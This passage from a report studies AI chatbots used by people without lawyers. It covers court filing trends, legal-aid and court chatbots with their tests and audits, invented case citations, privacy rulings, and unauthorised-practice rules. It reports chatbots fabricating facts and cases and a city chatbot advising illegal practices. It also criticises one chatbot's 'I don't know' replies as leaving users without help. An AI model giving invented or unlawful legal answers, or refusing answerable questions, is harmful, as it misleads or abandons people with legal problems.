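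Among people who sue, poorer people seem about as likely as the rest to use AI. Cohen-Sasson found fee waivers in 27.3% of cases with AI-like complaints and 24.4% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. In the general population, poorer Americans are much less likely to use chatbots, so the gap may arise mainly in who goes to court.

Most people who filed AI-like complaints do not appear to be habitual litigants. For 79.4% of these complaints, the plaintiff's name had not appeared earlier in Cohen-Sasson's sample, compared with 70.2% of other complaints. Some of these plaintiffs may still have sued before in a state court or in another kind of case.

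The figures also don't suggest that many self-represented litigants had given up a lawyer. Cases with lawyers fell by about 1,000 a quarter in Cohen-Sasson's data, in part because of a decline in "other statutory" cases that began before ChatGPT. Even if all of these had become self-represented cases, they would explain less than half of the increase. More people may have given up lawyers than the net fall shows, however, because new clients may have replaced some of them.

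### Work for judges and clerks

A court logs each motion, response, order and hearing in a case as a docket entry. Shah and Levy counted the entries made in the first 180 days of each case in the 54 federal districts with complete records. Self-represented cases averaged 16.9 entries before ChatGPT and 23.3 in the second quarter of 2025. The number of these cases also grew, so their total entries in the average court rose by 158%. The growth in cases contributed more to this rise than the growth in entries per case.

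Entries per case also rose by 23% where both sides had lawyers, from 18.2 to 22.5. There are still about five times as many of these cases as self-represented ones. If the averages hold for the whole country, cases with lawyers on both sides account for well over half of the additional docket entries. This supports Georgetown Law's complaint that the debate blames people without lawyers for a strain they did not cause alone.

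Docket entries are a crude measure of work, because a one-line order counts the same as a hundred-page motion. So far, self-represented cases are ending as quickly as they did before the pandemic. Either the courts had spare capacity, or judges and clerks are working harder or giving each case less attention, but the records don't show which.

A Minnesota case shows how chatbots can add to a court's workload. Donald Sauve, a 69-year-old man who now lives in his car, sued his ex-wife, her lawyer and a state judge after his divorce. A federal court dismissed his handwritten complaint within a month because it had no power to hear the dispute. Three months later he filed a typed complaint, written with ChatGPT and Claude, and 50 other documents. Court staff had to read and catalogue all of them before Judge Patrick Schiltz dismissed the case again, according to The Decoder's *The AI justice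 gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork*, which summarises a *New York Times* report. Schiltz calls the trend "an existential threat to the federal courts". But Michael Scudder, a federal appeals judge, has written that AI offers "great promise for enhancing access to justice" for people who cannot pay a lawyer.

Extra filings also raise the other side's legal costs. An English family lawyer told the Law Gazette how much time it takes to work through a list of useless citations that a self-represented opponent got from ChatGPT. If the other party is another tenant, or a former spouse with little money, the free advice adds to that person's legal bill.

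### The Federal Court of Australia

Australia's Federal Court has had a similar increase in cases brought by self-represented people. It assigned 861 of these cases to judges in the year to June 2026, up from 477 the year before (EconoTimes, *Australian Court Reports More Cases Involving Self-Represented Litigants*, 2026). The court's chief justice gave lower figures for calendar years, 247 in 2024 and 405 in 2025 (Mortimer, *Litigants in person and the Administration of Justice*, 2026). The two series must count different things, but both rose by more than 60% in a year.

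More than half of the 861 cases concerned migration (So, 2026, *Federal Court fields major uptick in self-litigated cases*), which suggests a cause other than AI. In another Australian federal court, migration filings of all kinds rose by 64% in 2024–25 (QLS Proctor, 2025, *Huge jump in federal court filings*). If more people have visa disputes, more of them will appear without a lawyer, whatever software they use. But migration doesn't explain the whole increase, because self-represented employment cases also rose, from 19 in 2024 to 57 in 2025.

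Mortimer attributes the long-term increase to several causes, including legal fees, patchy legal aid, online filing and the amount of legal material on the internet. AI makes documents even easier to produce, but the court's figures do not show how much AI has contributed to the increase. The court and the University of New South Wales are now studying why people represent themselves (Neilson (2026), in *Federal Court to review self-represented litigants*). The researchers hope to learn more from a decade of data (Neilson (2026), in *Federal Court wants to know what drives unrepresented litigants*).

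The Australian evidence is most useful on workload because the court looked at more than the number of documents. It compared 15 recent cases that had a self-represented party with 15 that did not, drawn from three areas of law. In employment law and in administrative and human rights law, the cases with a self-represented party produced about three times as many emails and two to three times as many orders and court dates. There was no significant difference in migration cases.

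The sample has only five self-represented cases in each area, but the judges' answers to a survey by Mortimer fit the same pattern. About half of the court's 58 full-time judges replied. Outside migration, 86% of them said that cases with self-represented people took "much more time", but several described self-represented migration applicants as cooperative. The court states in its annual report that self-represented cases can need two to three times as many orders and court dates. Applying that ratio to all 861 cases would exaggerate the burden, since most of them are in the one area where the court found no difference.

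In December 2025, frequent or vexatious litigants accounted for 7% of the self-represented people before the court and 20% of self-represented cases. Half of the cases involved someone suing for the first time. A higher fee, or another rule designed to deter frequent litigants, would also keep out many first-time ones.

The court rejected documents 244 times in 2025, compared with 80 in 2023, mostly because a court official considered the claim frivolous or an abuse of process. These attempts never become cases, so a count of cases understates how many people are trying to sue. Shah and Levy's figures may also leave out such attempts if American clerks return defective papers before opening a case.

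Mortimer considers people's use of AI inevitable and does not propose to stop it. She wants court officials to meet first-time litigants early and refer them to free legal help where possible. The court may also test a closed AI system that would turn a person's answers in such a meeting into a clear, chronological account of the claim. That would address the difficulty Lou and Shin identified in turning a confused story into a usable legal question, and an official would be present to ask about missing facts. The court has not yet tried the system, and Mortimer says the wider programme needs more money and staff.

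### State courts

State and local courts handle over 90% of American civil cases, but nobody has yet published a comparable study of them. Shah and Levy have begun collecting state data and expect a larger effect than in federal court, because state courts have lower fees and simpler rules. The federal increase of about 18,000 cases a year is tiny compared with the roughly twenty million cases that state courts receive.

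The federal pattern may not carry over, however, to courts like Colorado's county courts, where most people without lawyers are defendants. A tenant or debtor who uses a chatbot well files an answer in an existing case, which does not increase the number of cases. In state courts, the effect would therefore appear as fewer default judgments and more defendants who reply.

If debt collectors use AI to sue more people, more defendants will represent themselves, and anyone who counts only self-represented cases might mistake the increase for better access to justice.

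Even where tenants have a right to a free lawyer, some still need other help. Since 2017, New York law has guaranteed a free lawyer to low-income tenants facing eviction. Sateesh Nori, a legal aid lawyer, told the *New York Times* that up to half of these tenants still appear in court without one, according to The Decoder.

### Getting into court as a benefit in itself

New plaintiffs may gain something even if most of them lose. Cohen-Sasson cites a long tradition of research on procedural justice, which holds that people value a fair hearing apart from the result. On this view, someone whose claim a judge has considered and dismissed is better off than someone who could never bring it. More filings can also mean more successes, even if each person's chances stay the same. In the federal courts, the additional successes are nearly all settlements, because self-represented people win fewer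 than 1% of the cases that end within 180 days.

Some litigants describe such a benefit. Mortimer quotes one "of modest means" who, at the end of a five-day trial, expressed gratitude for living in a country where any citizen could get a hearing. Another wrote of crying with happiness because the judge greeted them by name and had obviously read their papers. This made them more determined to follow the rules and file only what was necessary.

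Both Australians had met a judge. Nearly half of the AI-like complaints in Cohen-Sasson's sample ended before the defendant answered, so many of those plaintiffs may have had no contact with a judge beyond a written order. As filings rise, each plaintiff can also expect less of the attention that made the experience worthwhile for the two Australians.

A hearing can also be expensive for the person who asked for it. An American plaintiff without a fee waiver loses the court fee and the time spent on the case. In most kinds of case in Australia's Federal Court, the loser must also pay the winner's legal costs. Mortimer describes people who do not pay these costs and then face bankruptcy proceedings brought by the winning side.

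## Services built for people without lawyers

Courts, nonprofits and legal aid organisations now run chatbots for people without lawyers. Unlike Caddy and the Southwark housing chatbot, most of these chatbots opened to the public without a comparison group, so the evidence about them is mainly usage counts, user ratings and the organisations' own tests.

### Beagle+ in British Columbia

People's Law School, a nonprofit in British Columbia, Canada, publishes plain explanations of the law. Its chatbot, Beagle+, answers questions by retrieving material from the organisation's two websites. Volunteer lawyers review the articles on both sites. According to People's Law School's *Beagle+*, the chatbot can describe someone's rights and possible next steps but cannot tell them what to do, because that would be legal advice.

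Before the launch in February 2024, three lawyers graded the chatbot's replies to 42 difficult questions from real people. The websites did not answer 17 of these questions, so the test also covered whether the chatbot would decline to answer. According to People's Law School's *How to test a GenAI chatbot* (2025), a reply was safe if it was accurate on the points that affected someone's rights or next steps. The lawyers also judged whether the reply's tone and wording would help the person act. The table shows five of the seven versions they tested in autumn 2023.

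| Version | Safe | Unsafe or very unsafe | Very valuable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, first set of instructions | 35 | 7 | 1 |
| GPT-4, first set | 37 | 5 | 0 |
| GPT-4, second set | 41 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4, third set | 40 | 2 | 10 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, third set | 41 | 1 | 25 |

Safety stopped improving once the developers combined GPT-4 with better instructions, and later changes mostly made the replies more useful. In the third set of instructions, the developers asked for links to the source and simpler language. The last version made one mistake, which was still "very unsafe". The developers tested dozens of versions on the same questions, so they may have unintentionally fitted the chatbot to the test.

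People's Law School's *Beagle+ fetches access to justice* (2025) reports 99% accuracy at launch. That cannot be a score on the 42 questions, since a single mistake would lower the score to 98%. The organisation's lawyers have also read every conversation since the launch and judged 99% of them legally accurate. More than 6,000 people used Beagle+ in 2024, so if each had one conversation, about 60 received an answer that needed improvement. The staff corrected the underlying article or the chatbot's instructions in every case, but only after the person had received the faulty answer. For example, the chatbot now asks which level of court is involved when that is unclear.

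People's Law School compares the 79% of users who found Beagle+ helpful with the 77% of people in a Canadian government survey who found legal professionals helpful. The two figures measure different things, because Beagle+ users rated an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, often before they could have acted on it, while the survey asked people about help with an actual legal problem. Cyberjustice Laboratory's *AI as a Gateway to Justice* describes the 79% as a share of those who responded, who may number far fewer than 6,000.

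The same article describes a mistake that users could not have caught. An early version of Beagle+ supported the common but false belief that private car sales are always final. Someone who already believed this would probably have rated the answer as helpful.

### Legal Aid of North Carolina's LIA

Legal Aid of North Carolina opened its chatbot, LIA, in July 2024 with money from a private donor. The organisation's *LANC Innovation Lab Project Overview* (2025) describes how LIA works. Staff copied their self-help guides into Word documents, and the chatbot is supposed to answer only from these. If the documents do not cover a question, it should reply "I don't know". Staff can change its answers by editing a document, without programming. After Hurricane Helene in autumn 2024, they added information on disaster relief within days.

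LIA answers general questions about problems such as eviction, child custody and debt, in English and Spanish, and refers people to legal clinics and other services. It can also interpret messages like "I got go cort what i do".

By June 2025, LIA had handled more than 15,000 conversations and had about 2,000 users a month. However, 15,000 conversations over eleven months is fewer than 1,400 a month, which is less than one per user. Use may have grown, or the organisation may count people as users if they opened the chat window without asking anything. The figures predate LIA 2.0, which Legal Aid of North Carolina (2025) launched that November with faster and, it says, more dependable software.

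The organisation says that restricting LIA to its own documents avoids hallucinations. The restriction probably reduces them, but Alaska's courts found that it does not eliminate them.

### Alaska's probate assistant

The Alaska Court System hired LawDroid, the company that built LIA, to make a probate chatbot called the Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA). Probate is the court process for passing on a dead person's property. The court wanted a cheap equivalent of its family law helpline, where employees guide callers for free. NBC News' *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn't go smoothly* (2026) reports that the project was supposed to take three months but took more than fifteen.

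AVA was supposed to use only the court's own material, but its answers still included made-up facts with every model the team tried. When someone asked where to get legal help, it suggested the alumni network of Alaska's law school, which does not exist. Early versions also offered condolences. These annoyed test users, since people in mourning had already heard enough of them, so the developers removed them.

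The team wrote 91 test questions, such as which form transfers a dead relative's car. Checking the answers by hand took too long, so they cut the list to 16, including some that AVA had previously got wrong. Stacey Marz, the court system's administrative director, said the answers needed to be "100% accurate". A test of 16 questions is far too small to establish that. Even if AVA answered all 16 correctly, its true error rate on similar questions could be as high as 17%. If it answered all 91 correctly, the upper limit would be about 3%.

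The Alaska Court System's *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA)* opened in January 2026, according to Court Leader's Advantage (2026), a podcast for court managers. Marz told NBC News that the court had scaled back its goals because it was not confident that a chatbot could do what its human facilitators do. AVA warns users that it may make mistakes and asks them to check each answer against the linked court pages. The advice is sensible, but the Reddit posts about AI and legal problems suggest that few people follow it.

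The court also tried to write advice for the public on using general chatbots, sorting uses into red, amber and green. It gave up because the same use could be safe in one case and risky in another. It now trains clerks, librarians and self-help staff to talk with people who bring in AI-written drafts (Butler, 2026, *When courts meet GenAI*).

### An outside audit in Nevada

AVA's transcripts may eventually go to outside auditors. Nevada's courts have already allowed this for their own chatbot, which covers family law and probate and works in more than 50 languages (Herndon, 2025, *Technology and Justice*). Keith Porcaro, a law professor at Duke University, and seven co-authors examined the chatbot in spring 2026 (Porcaro, D'Antuono and colleagues, 2026, *Audit Report for Nevada Self-Help Chatbot*).

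Duke Law's *Making AI Legal Self-Help Tools More Useful* (2026) reports ratings of the answers in 1,462 real user sessions on a five-point scale. The top grade, "helpful and actionable", required a correct answer with a next step the person could take. The bottom grade, "harmful", was for wrong or misleading answers that might hurt someone who followed them. About 46% of the answers (roughly 670 sessions) earned the top grade, and 1% (roughly 15 sessions) received the bottom one.

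This is better evidence than a user rating because the graders did not work for the courts and graded answers to real questions. It also suggests why "99% accurate" can give too favourable an impression, since an answer can be free of errors and still not tell a mother which form to file. Even in the final test of Beagle+, the lawyers considered only 25 of the 42 replies very valuable.

The auditors recommended making the chatbot better at recognising dangerous situations and at telling people when to call the emergency number or child protection services.

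Porcaro and his students had previously audited LIA's first six months, and Legal Aid of North Carolina let them publish the report. Such audits are still unusual.

### An assistant for all of Uzbekistan's laws

Alaska's court limited its chatbot to one area of law, but a commercial assistant in Uzbekistan searches the country's entire database of legislation and answers about 30,000 questions a month. In *Cloud and On-Premises Deployment of Uzbek Legal RAG via Targeted Retriever Fine-Tuning*, Danielyan, Avetisyan and Davtyan (2026) describe how they built the assistant but do not name it. Its users include professionals and organisations as well as members of the public, so it is unclear from the total how many questions came from people who could not afford a lawyer.

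The developers tested it on 504 questions from 22 areas of law and used a language model to score the answers. The model's scores agreed fairly well with human experts' scores on a sample of 52 questions. Each measure in the table runs from 0 to 1.

| Model writing the answers | Overall | Completeness | Freedom from hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (the one in use) | 0.850 | 0.831 | 0.772 |
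| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.817 | 0.653 | 0.911 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.809 | 0.659 | 0.990 |

Danielyan and colleagues chose the model with the highest overall score, but it was also the most prone to hallucination of these three. GPT-5.4 was too expensive, but Flash-Lite was within their budget. The overall score does not show the trade-off between fuller answers and shorter, more reliable ones. A lawyer might well prefer the fuller answers, since she can discard what is wrong, but the shorter ones may be safer for a tenant who cannot tell which sentence is invented.

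Users of the product cast 479 votes, of which 375 (78%) were positive. At 30,000 questions a month, 479 votes would be under 2% of even one month's questions, and people who vote may be unusually pleased or annoyed. The developers also offer a version that runs on a client's own computers, but it collects no votes because those clients cannot let their data leave their own systems.

### New York City's MyCity chatbot

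New York City built its chatbot for small business owners, but many of its mistakes concerned the rights of tenants and workers. The city promised "trusted information" from more than 2,000 of its own web pages. In 2024, the news site The Markup asked the chatbot basic questions. The chatbot replied that businesses could take their workers' tips and refuse cash, and that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers (The City, 2024). All of this is illegal in New York, with rare exceptions for some landlords.

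A landlord who believed the chatbot's answer about vouchers might have been satisfied with it, even though the family he turned away lost a home. User ratings cannot measure this kind of harm because the person harmed never used the chatbot.

Offenhartz (2024) reports in *New York City’s AI chatbot has been telling businesses to break the law* that the city left the chatbot online. Ingrid Lewis-Martin, the mayor's chief adviser, compared it to the online map service MapQuest, which also made mistakes in its early days and then improved. The New York City Comptroller later reviewed the wider MyCity project and concluded in *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation’s MyCity System* that the chatbot seemed unable to give accurate or consistent information.

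In January 2026, the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars (Vice). The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that he decided to end it to help close a budget gap. Reporters had published the chatbot's errors almost two years earlier.

MyCity's failure shows that official sources are not enough to make a chatbot reliable. Alaska's court used its own web pages, and its chatbot also made things up. The court delayed its launch by a year to deal with the errors, while New York kept a faulty service open. MyCity was also built when models were much weaker, so a current model using the same 2,000 pages would probably do better.

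### Narrow and broad services

The table lists the services roughly from narrowest to broadest. It includes a second chatbot from British Columbia, run by the nonprofit Justice Education Society.

| Service | Law it covers | Where its answers come from | Route to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVA, Alaska | Probate | The court's web pages | Links to self-help pages |
| LIA, North Carolina | Common civil problems | Legal aid's own guides | Referrals to clinics and legal aid |
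| Beagle+, British Columbia | Everyday legal problems | Two websites that lawyers review | List of free and low-cost advice |
| Justice Education Society, British Columbia | Everyday legal problems | 20 government, court and other websites | Staff on the same site, on weekdays |
| Uzbek assistant | All national legislation | The national legal database | None described |

A small library is easier to check. One lawyer can read everything AVA draws on, but nobody could read all of a country's legislation. A larger library also makes each answer more expensive. The Uzbek assistant sends 50 passages to the model with every question, partly because the country's laws refer to one another so often. At the developers' price limit, processing those passages costs 17 to 27 cents per question. AVA's developer told NBC News that 20 questions cost about 11 cents in one setup, or roughly half a cent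 each.

But people's problems often span more than one area of law. A woman whose father has died may need to settle his estate and also find out whether she can stay in the flat he rented. AVA can help her with the estate but not the flat. LIA can also leave users without help when it answers "I don't know". Legal Aid of North Carolina admits that this caution may frustrate users, and someone who gets no answer may ask ChatGPT instead. In that case the refusal protects the organisation more than the user. Referring the user to a person when LIA can't answer would be much more useful.

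Services that refer complicated cases to people need enough staff to handle them. Georgia Appleseed, which tested general chatbots on school discipline, has its own tool, Seedmore, which uses Georgia education law and refers complicated cases to the organisation's staff. Georgia Appleseed gives legal help to about 300 families a year, while Georgia's schools suspend or expel more than 130,000 students. If 1% of those students' families reached the staff through Seedmore, the staff would have about 1,300 new cases, more than four times the number of families they help now.

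The Justice Education Society expanded its chatbot to 20 sources in 2026 and has staff on the same site who answer by live chat, phone or text from 11am to 2pm on weekdays, according to its *LegalHelpBC Services*. The staff give information and referrals, including to lawyers. A person with an urgent problem at night has only the chatbot until the next working day.

### What the usage figures leave out

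The published figures do not show how many users were poor or what happened to their legal problems, partly for privacy reasons. The Alaska Court System tells people not to give AVA any personal or financial information, so the transcripts do not show who could have paid a lawyer. A service could ask one optional question about income, separately from the chat, and invite people to answer a short survey three months later.

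The counts are also hard to compare because Beagle+ reports people, LIA reports both conversations and monthly users, and the Uzbek assistant reports questions. A person who asks twenty questions over three conversations could be counted as one user, three conversations or twenty questions.

Star ratings may partly measure how comforting a reply is. Legal Aid of North Carolina notes that LIA often gets high ratings for sympathetic replies to messages like "I'm overwhelmed during my case". Those replies may be worth having, but their ratings do not show whether LIA's answers about eviction are good.

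AVA offers an unusually good chance to measure results because a court runs it and it covers only one kind of case. The court could compare how many probate forms it returns for correction, and how long estates take to settle, before and after the launch. If it introduced AVA to some visitors, chosen at random, it could also separate the chatbot's effect from the effects of other changes.

### What a chatbot costs per person

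The software is cheap, and staff time is the larger cost. The Cyberjustice Laboratory puts Beagle+'s running cost at under $200 a month. In *Chatbots for justice*, Runyon (2025) advises courts and nonprofits to set aside at least 30% of one person's time for the legal content and checking, and 30% of another's for the technical work.

These figures allow a rough comparison with a legal aid appointment under the following assumptions. Staff cost $50 an hour, including overheads, and work 1,800 hours a year. Building the chatbot takes a year at Runyon's staffing level, and the chatbot lasts three years. After the launch, only the person responsible for content and checking stays on. The service has 6,000 users a year, as Beagle+ did in 2024, and each asks four questions.

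| Cost | Per year | Per user | Per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building it (1,080 hours, spread over three years) | $18,000 | $3.00 | $0.75 |
| Upkeep and checking (540 hours) | $27,000 | $4.50 | $1.13 |
| Software | $2,400 | $0.40 | $0.10 |
| Total | $47,400 | $7.90 | $1.98 |

If an appointment takes an hour with the client and half an hour of other work, it costs $75 at the same hourly rate, more than nine times the cost of serving one chatbot user. Staff time makes up about 95% of the chatbot's cost, so cheaper models would hardly change this comparison.

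The number of users matters far more. With fewer than about 630 users a year, the chatbot would cost more per person than an appointment, and a probate assistant in a state as small as Alaska could plausibly have that few. More users also mean more conversations to check. The 540 hours allow only about five minutes for each user's conversation. At that pace, checking the conversations of 24,000 users would take more than one full-time reviewer, so a popular service must either hire more reviewers or check only a sample.

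An appointment also does more than a chatbot. Suppose an appointment changes the result for one client in five, at a cost of $375 per changed result. The chatbot would cost less per changed result if it changed the result for more than one user in 47. If harmful answers also made 1% of users lose a result they would otherwise have had, it would need to help about one in 32. Those rates are low, but nobody has measured whether any of these services reaches them.

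A bad service can be expensive by the same standard. MyCity's chatbot reportedly cost half a million dollars, which would have paid for about 6,700 appointments.

### How legal aid organisations use AI

In a 2025 survey reported by LawSites, 74% of legal aid organisations used AI. They commonly used it for internal work such as summarising documents, legal research, analysis, translation and "development work", which in nonprofits usually means fundraising. 26% of respondents used AI every day. Respondents worried most about confidentiality and the quality of answers, and considerably less about cost.

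Everlaw, a company that sells legal software, ran the survey with three partners, including LawSites itself. People interested in AI may have been more likely to reply. The survey's claim that legal aid is adopting AI at twice the rate of other lawyers is doubtful, because it compares the 74% with 37% from another survey that asked only about generative AI. The 74% is also out of date, and the current share is probably higher.

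AI could also change how people first reach legal aid. In 2025, Legal Aid of North Carolina was testing a voice system that takes down callers' details at any hour and in several languages. The organisation has about 200 lawyers and hears from some 300,000 people a year, so it has good reason to automate the first call. The test should count the callers who hang up, because American legal aid organisations already lose touch with many people who qualify for help.

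Several organisations are building public chatbots too. LawDroid developed one called LAVA for the Atlanta Legal Aid Society with a grant from the Legal Services Corporation. According to Atlanta Legal Aid Society's *LAVA Overview* (2025), it answers in two languages, using articles that a lawyer has checked. LawDroid also supplies the chatbots in North Carolina and Alaska. Using the same supplier lets the three projects share lessons, but it also exposes them all to that company's mistakes and prices.

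Tools for staff are easier to release than tools for the public. Lone Star Legal Aid in Texas opened two internal chatbots in spring 2026, one for legal research and one for office policies. Its public chatbot, NAVI, is meant to combine information from several organisations and direct people to help in their county. NAVI had not yet opened in September, when *From Pilot to Practice* (Ayala, 2026) described preparing it for the public as the more complex task. The organisation has decided to run its AI on its own computers, partly so that its bill does not grow with every question.

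## Harm to users, liability and the rules on who may give legal advice

The best-documented harm from legal chatbots is the invented court case. Someone copies a citation from a chatbot into a court filing, and the judge or the other side finds that the case does not exist. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC, a Paris business school, began collecting court decisions about such filings in April 2025. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that he had found 2,334 decisions in dozens of countries by late November 2026.

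Most of the filings came from people without lawyers. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted the American entries in October and found that 885 of 1,492 (59%) involved self-represented litigants. In Canada, Law360 Canada reports that 87 of 111 decisions (78%) did. Lawyers account for nearly all the rest.

The number of cases seems to be falling. Charlotin recorded 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the first half of the fourth. He attributes the fall mainly to better models. But the newest figures are incomplete, because he keeps finding older decisions. His list grew by 150 cases between 12 October and 23 November, but it had only 117 from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions were from earlier quarters. Judges also rule weeks or months after receiving a document, so some of these cases involve models people no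 longer use.

### Warnings, fines and lost filings

Courts usually treat self-represented people leniently. Charlotin lists 29 decisions about them from 20 to 29 May 2026. Judges warned or admonished 14 people, and the list shows no penalty for another eight. Three had to pay money ($1,000, $100 and 100 Canadian dollars). In the other four cases, the court struck out or discounted something the person had filed, or restricted what they could file. By Vaquill's count, American lawyers who had to pay owed a median of $3,000, including the other side's legal fees.

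A litigant named Guo was fined $100 in an Ohio appeal against a company called Meade Motorcars. Guo had used the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, and five of the cases Guo cited did not exist.

In a Wisconsin appeal in 2024, a credit union told the court that the cases cited by its self-represented opponent, Mehlhorn, were fictitious. She did not respond, and her next brief cited eight new cases, four of which the court could not find either, according to an older entry by Charlotin. The court only admonished her. Her behaviour suggests that she did not know how to check a citation, even after she was told that hers were false.

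In the harshest outcome in the May list, a Florida appeals court barred Robert Avery from filing anything more without a lawyer, after he had cited an invented legal rule and misdescribed a case. The order carried no monetary penalty, but it prevents someone who can't afford a lawyer from filing at all. Courts usually reserve such orders for people who file repeatedly, so the invented rule may not have been the only reason.

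A rule that New York's state courts adopted in June 2026 lets anyone prepare court papers with AI, but the person who files them certifies that they contain nothing false. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) objects that this duty falls on the people least able to carry it out, and found no research on whether they can judge AI-written legal text. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) adds that these people lack the commercial databases lawyers use and often do not know that AI can invent cases.

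However, some of the checking is free. The table adapts a list from Hicks (2026), *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, written for the nonprofit Free Law Project.

| Mistake | What catches it | Can a person without a lawyer do this? |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | A search of court records | Yes, with Free Law Project's free lookup tool |
| The case exists but does not support the point | Careful reading of the case | Sometimes |
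| A later court has overturned the case | A service that tracks later decisions | Usually only by paying |
| The argument damages the person's own case | A lawyer who knows the facts | No |

A court can therefore reasonably expect people to check that a case exists, if someone has told them how. The other three mistakes are harder for them to detect, and will matter more as invented cases become rarer. Hicks cites research by Harvey, a legal AI company, in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or dropped good arguments from earlier filings.

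### Harm that leaves no record

Charlotin's list includes only mistakes that a judge noticed and wrote about. Even if all 885 American entries came from federal courts, they would equal about 2% of the self-represented cases filed there in fiscal 2025 alone. Law360 Canada calls its count a minimum, because invented cases that both the judge and the other side missed can't be counted.

An invented case is also easier to notice than most mistakes. It draws attention even when it did not affect the result, for instance because the court had no power to hear the dispute. A person whom the judge warns and allows to file again may have lost only a few weeks.

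Worse mistakes can go unrecorded. Suppose a chatbot tells a tenant that she has 20 days to answer an eviction claim when she has five. She misses the deadline, and the court records a default judgment that looks like thousands of others. A man who is wrongly told that he does not qualify for a benefit never applies, so no court or agency has a record of him. A worker who accepts $500 for a $3,000 wage claim on a chatbot's advice appears in the statistics, if at all, as a settlement. None of these people would be in Charlotin's database, and some would never learn that the answer was wrong.

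The database also omits good filings, so it cannot show whether they outnumber the bad ones. Vera Scanlon, the chief magistrate judge of a federal court in New York, has seen "better pleadings" from self-represented people as well as invented cases, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions*.

Researchers could look for the hidden harm among people who lost by default. A court could ask a random sample of them whether they had sought advice, from whom, and what they had learned about the deadline. The answers would depend on memory, but chatbots often save old conversations, so some people could check their answers against those records.

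### Whether conversations with a chatbot stay private

American law has two protections that usually keep an opponent from reading what a client tells her lawyer. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications with a lawyer made to get legal advice, whether or not a lawsuit is likely. The work-product doctrine covers material that someone prepares for a lawsuit, such as notes on strategy. In 2026, several American courts had to decide whether either protection covers a conversation with a chatbot.

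Bradley Heppner, an executive charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million, used Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence. The FBI found about 31 such documents when it searched his home. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Judge Rakoff ruled that prosecutors could read them.

Rakoff gave three reasons why attorney-client privilege did not apply. First, Claude is not a lawyer. Second, the conversations were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train on them and disclose them to others, including government authorities. Third, Heppner had not used Claude to get legal advice from his lawyers, and they had not told him to use it. Rakoff considered this third point closer than the other two. The documents were not work product either, because Heppner had written them on his own initiative and they did not reflect his lawyers' strategy.

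Rakoff noted, as part of the third reason, that Claude replies that it cannot give formal legal advice. Such a disclaimer helps protect a company from the charge of practising law without a licence, but in this case it also helped deprive the user of confidentiality.

On the day Rakoff announced his decision, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan reached the opposite result for Sohyon Warner, who was suing her former employer without a lawyer. The company sought all material about her use of AI. According to Proskauer's *Michigan Federal Court Protects AI-Assisted Litigation Work Product*, the judge held that Warner could claim work-product protection even though she was representing herself. She would lose it only by giving the material to an opponent or disclosing it in a way likely to reach one. The judge reasoned that programs like ChatGPT "are tools, not persons", so using one did not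 forfeit the protection.

The fullest argument for protection comes from Dominguez Braswell (2026) in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc*, a Colorado case that Archie Morgan brought against his former employer. She pointed out that the federal rule for civil cases protects material prepared by a "party", with no mention of lawyers. A self-represented person is both party and advocate, so there can be no gap like the one between Heppner and his lawyers. She also rejected the idea that people give up all privacy when a company stores their words, because the same reasoning would apply to everyone with a Gmail account.

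A New York state court followed her reasoning in June and blocked a subpoena to OpenAI for a self-represented defendant's prompts, according to Lewis Brisbois' *Subpoena For AI Prompts Of Pro Se Civil Litigant Denied* (2026). The court also warned him that his use of AI was hindering the case and could lead to sanctions.

These rulings are compatible. Gregg and Clinton (2026) observe in *AI Discovery After Heppner* that the courts protected self-represented people in civil cases and refused protection to a criminal defendant who had lawyers. But all four rulings came from trial-level judges, whose decisions do not bind other courts. The three favourable ones also rest on the work-product doctrine, which applies only to preparation for litigation. A tenant who asks a chatbot, months before any dispute, whether she must report a burn in the carpet may have no protection. If she had asked a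 legal aid lawyer instead, privilege would have covered the question.

People with a little legal help may be in the weakest position. Rakoff added that even if Heppner had typed in privileged information from his lawyers, he gave up the privilege by sharing it with Claude. In a court that followed Rakoff, an American who pasted a lawyer's email into a chatbot, as one person in JUSTICE's British survey did, could lose the privilege for that email. So could someone who spent half an hour with a legal aid lawyer and then asked a chatbot to explain the advice.

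Courts often issue protective orders that restrict what each side may do with the other's confidential documents, and these orders can also limit the use of AI tools. Dominguez Braswell required Morgan to name the AI tool he had used and barred him from putting confidential documents into ordinary versions of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Morgan had complained that such limits would leave him without modern tools while his opponent's law firm kept its own.

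People can also break the restriction while believing they have complied. Airbnb is suing Alan Tillman, who has no lawyer, over trademarks. He gave an AI agent, OpenAI's Codex, access to a folder that held Airbnb's confidential files, and argued that he had uploaded nothing because the files stayed on his own drive. In December 2026, a federal magistrate judge in Kansas held that giving the agent access was enough to break the protective order (Robinson, 2026, *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission*).

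Protective orders are more common in employment and business cases than in eviction or debt cases, so the rule will affect few tenants. But a worker suing over dismissal may receive hundreds of pages of confidential personnel records. She would have to read them without a consumer chatbot or pay for a more secure one.

### Who may give legal advice

Rules on the unauthorised practice of law forbid people without a law licence from doing legal work for others. They vary between American states but commonly cover giving advice on a particular person's situation, drafting legal documents for someone else, and speaking for another person in court. Anyone may give general legal information. Breaking the rules can be a crime.

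The case for restricting who may give legal advice is that clients cannot judge the advice before they rely on it, and often cannot judge it afterwards. A licence assures them that an adviser has passed an examination, must keep their secrets and avoid conflicts of interest, and can lose the right to practise. A small mistake can also be permanent. In many courts, a debtor who answers a lawsuit without objecting to how she received the papers cannot raise that objection later, even if it would have ended the case.

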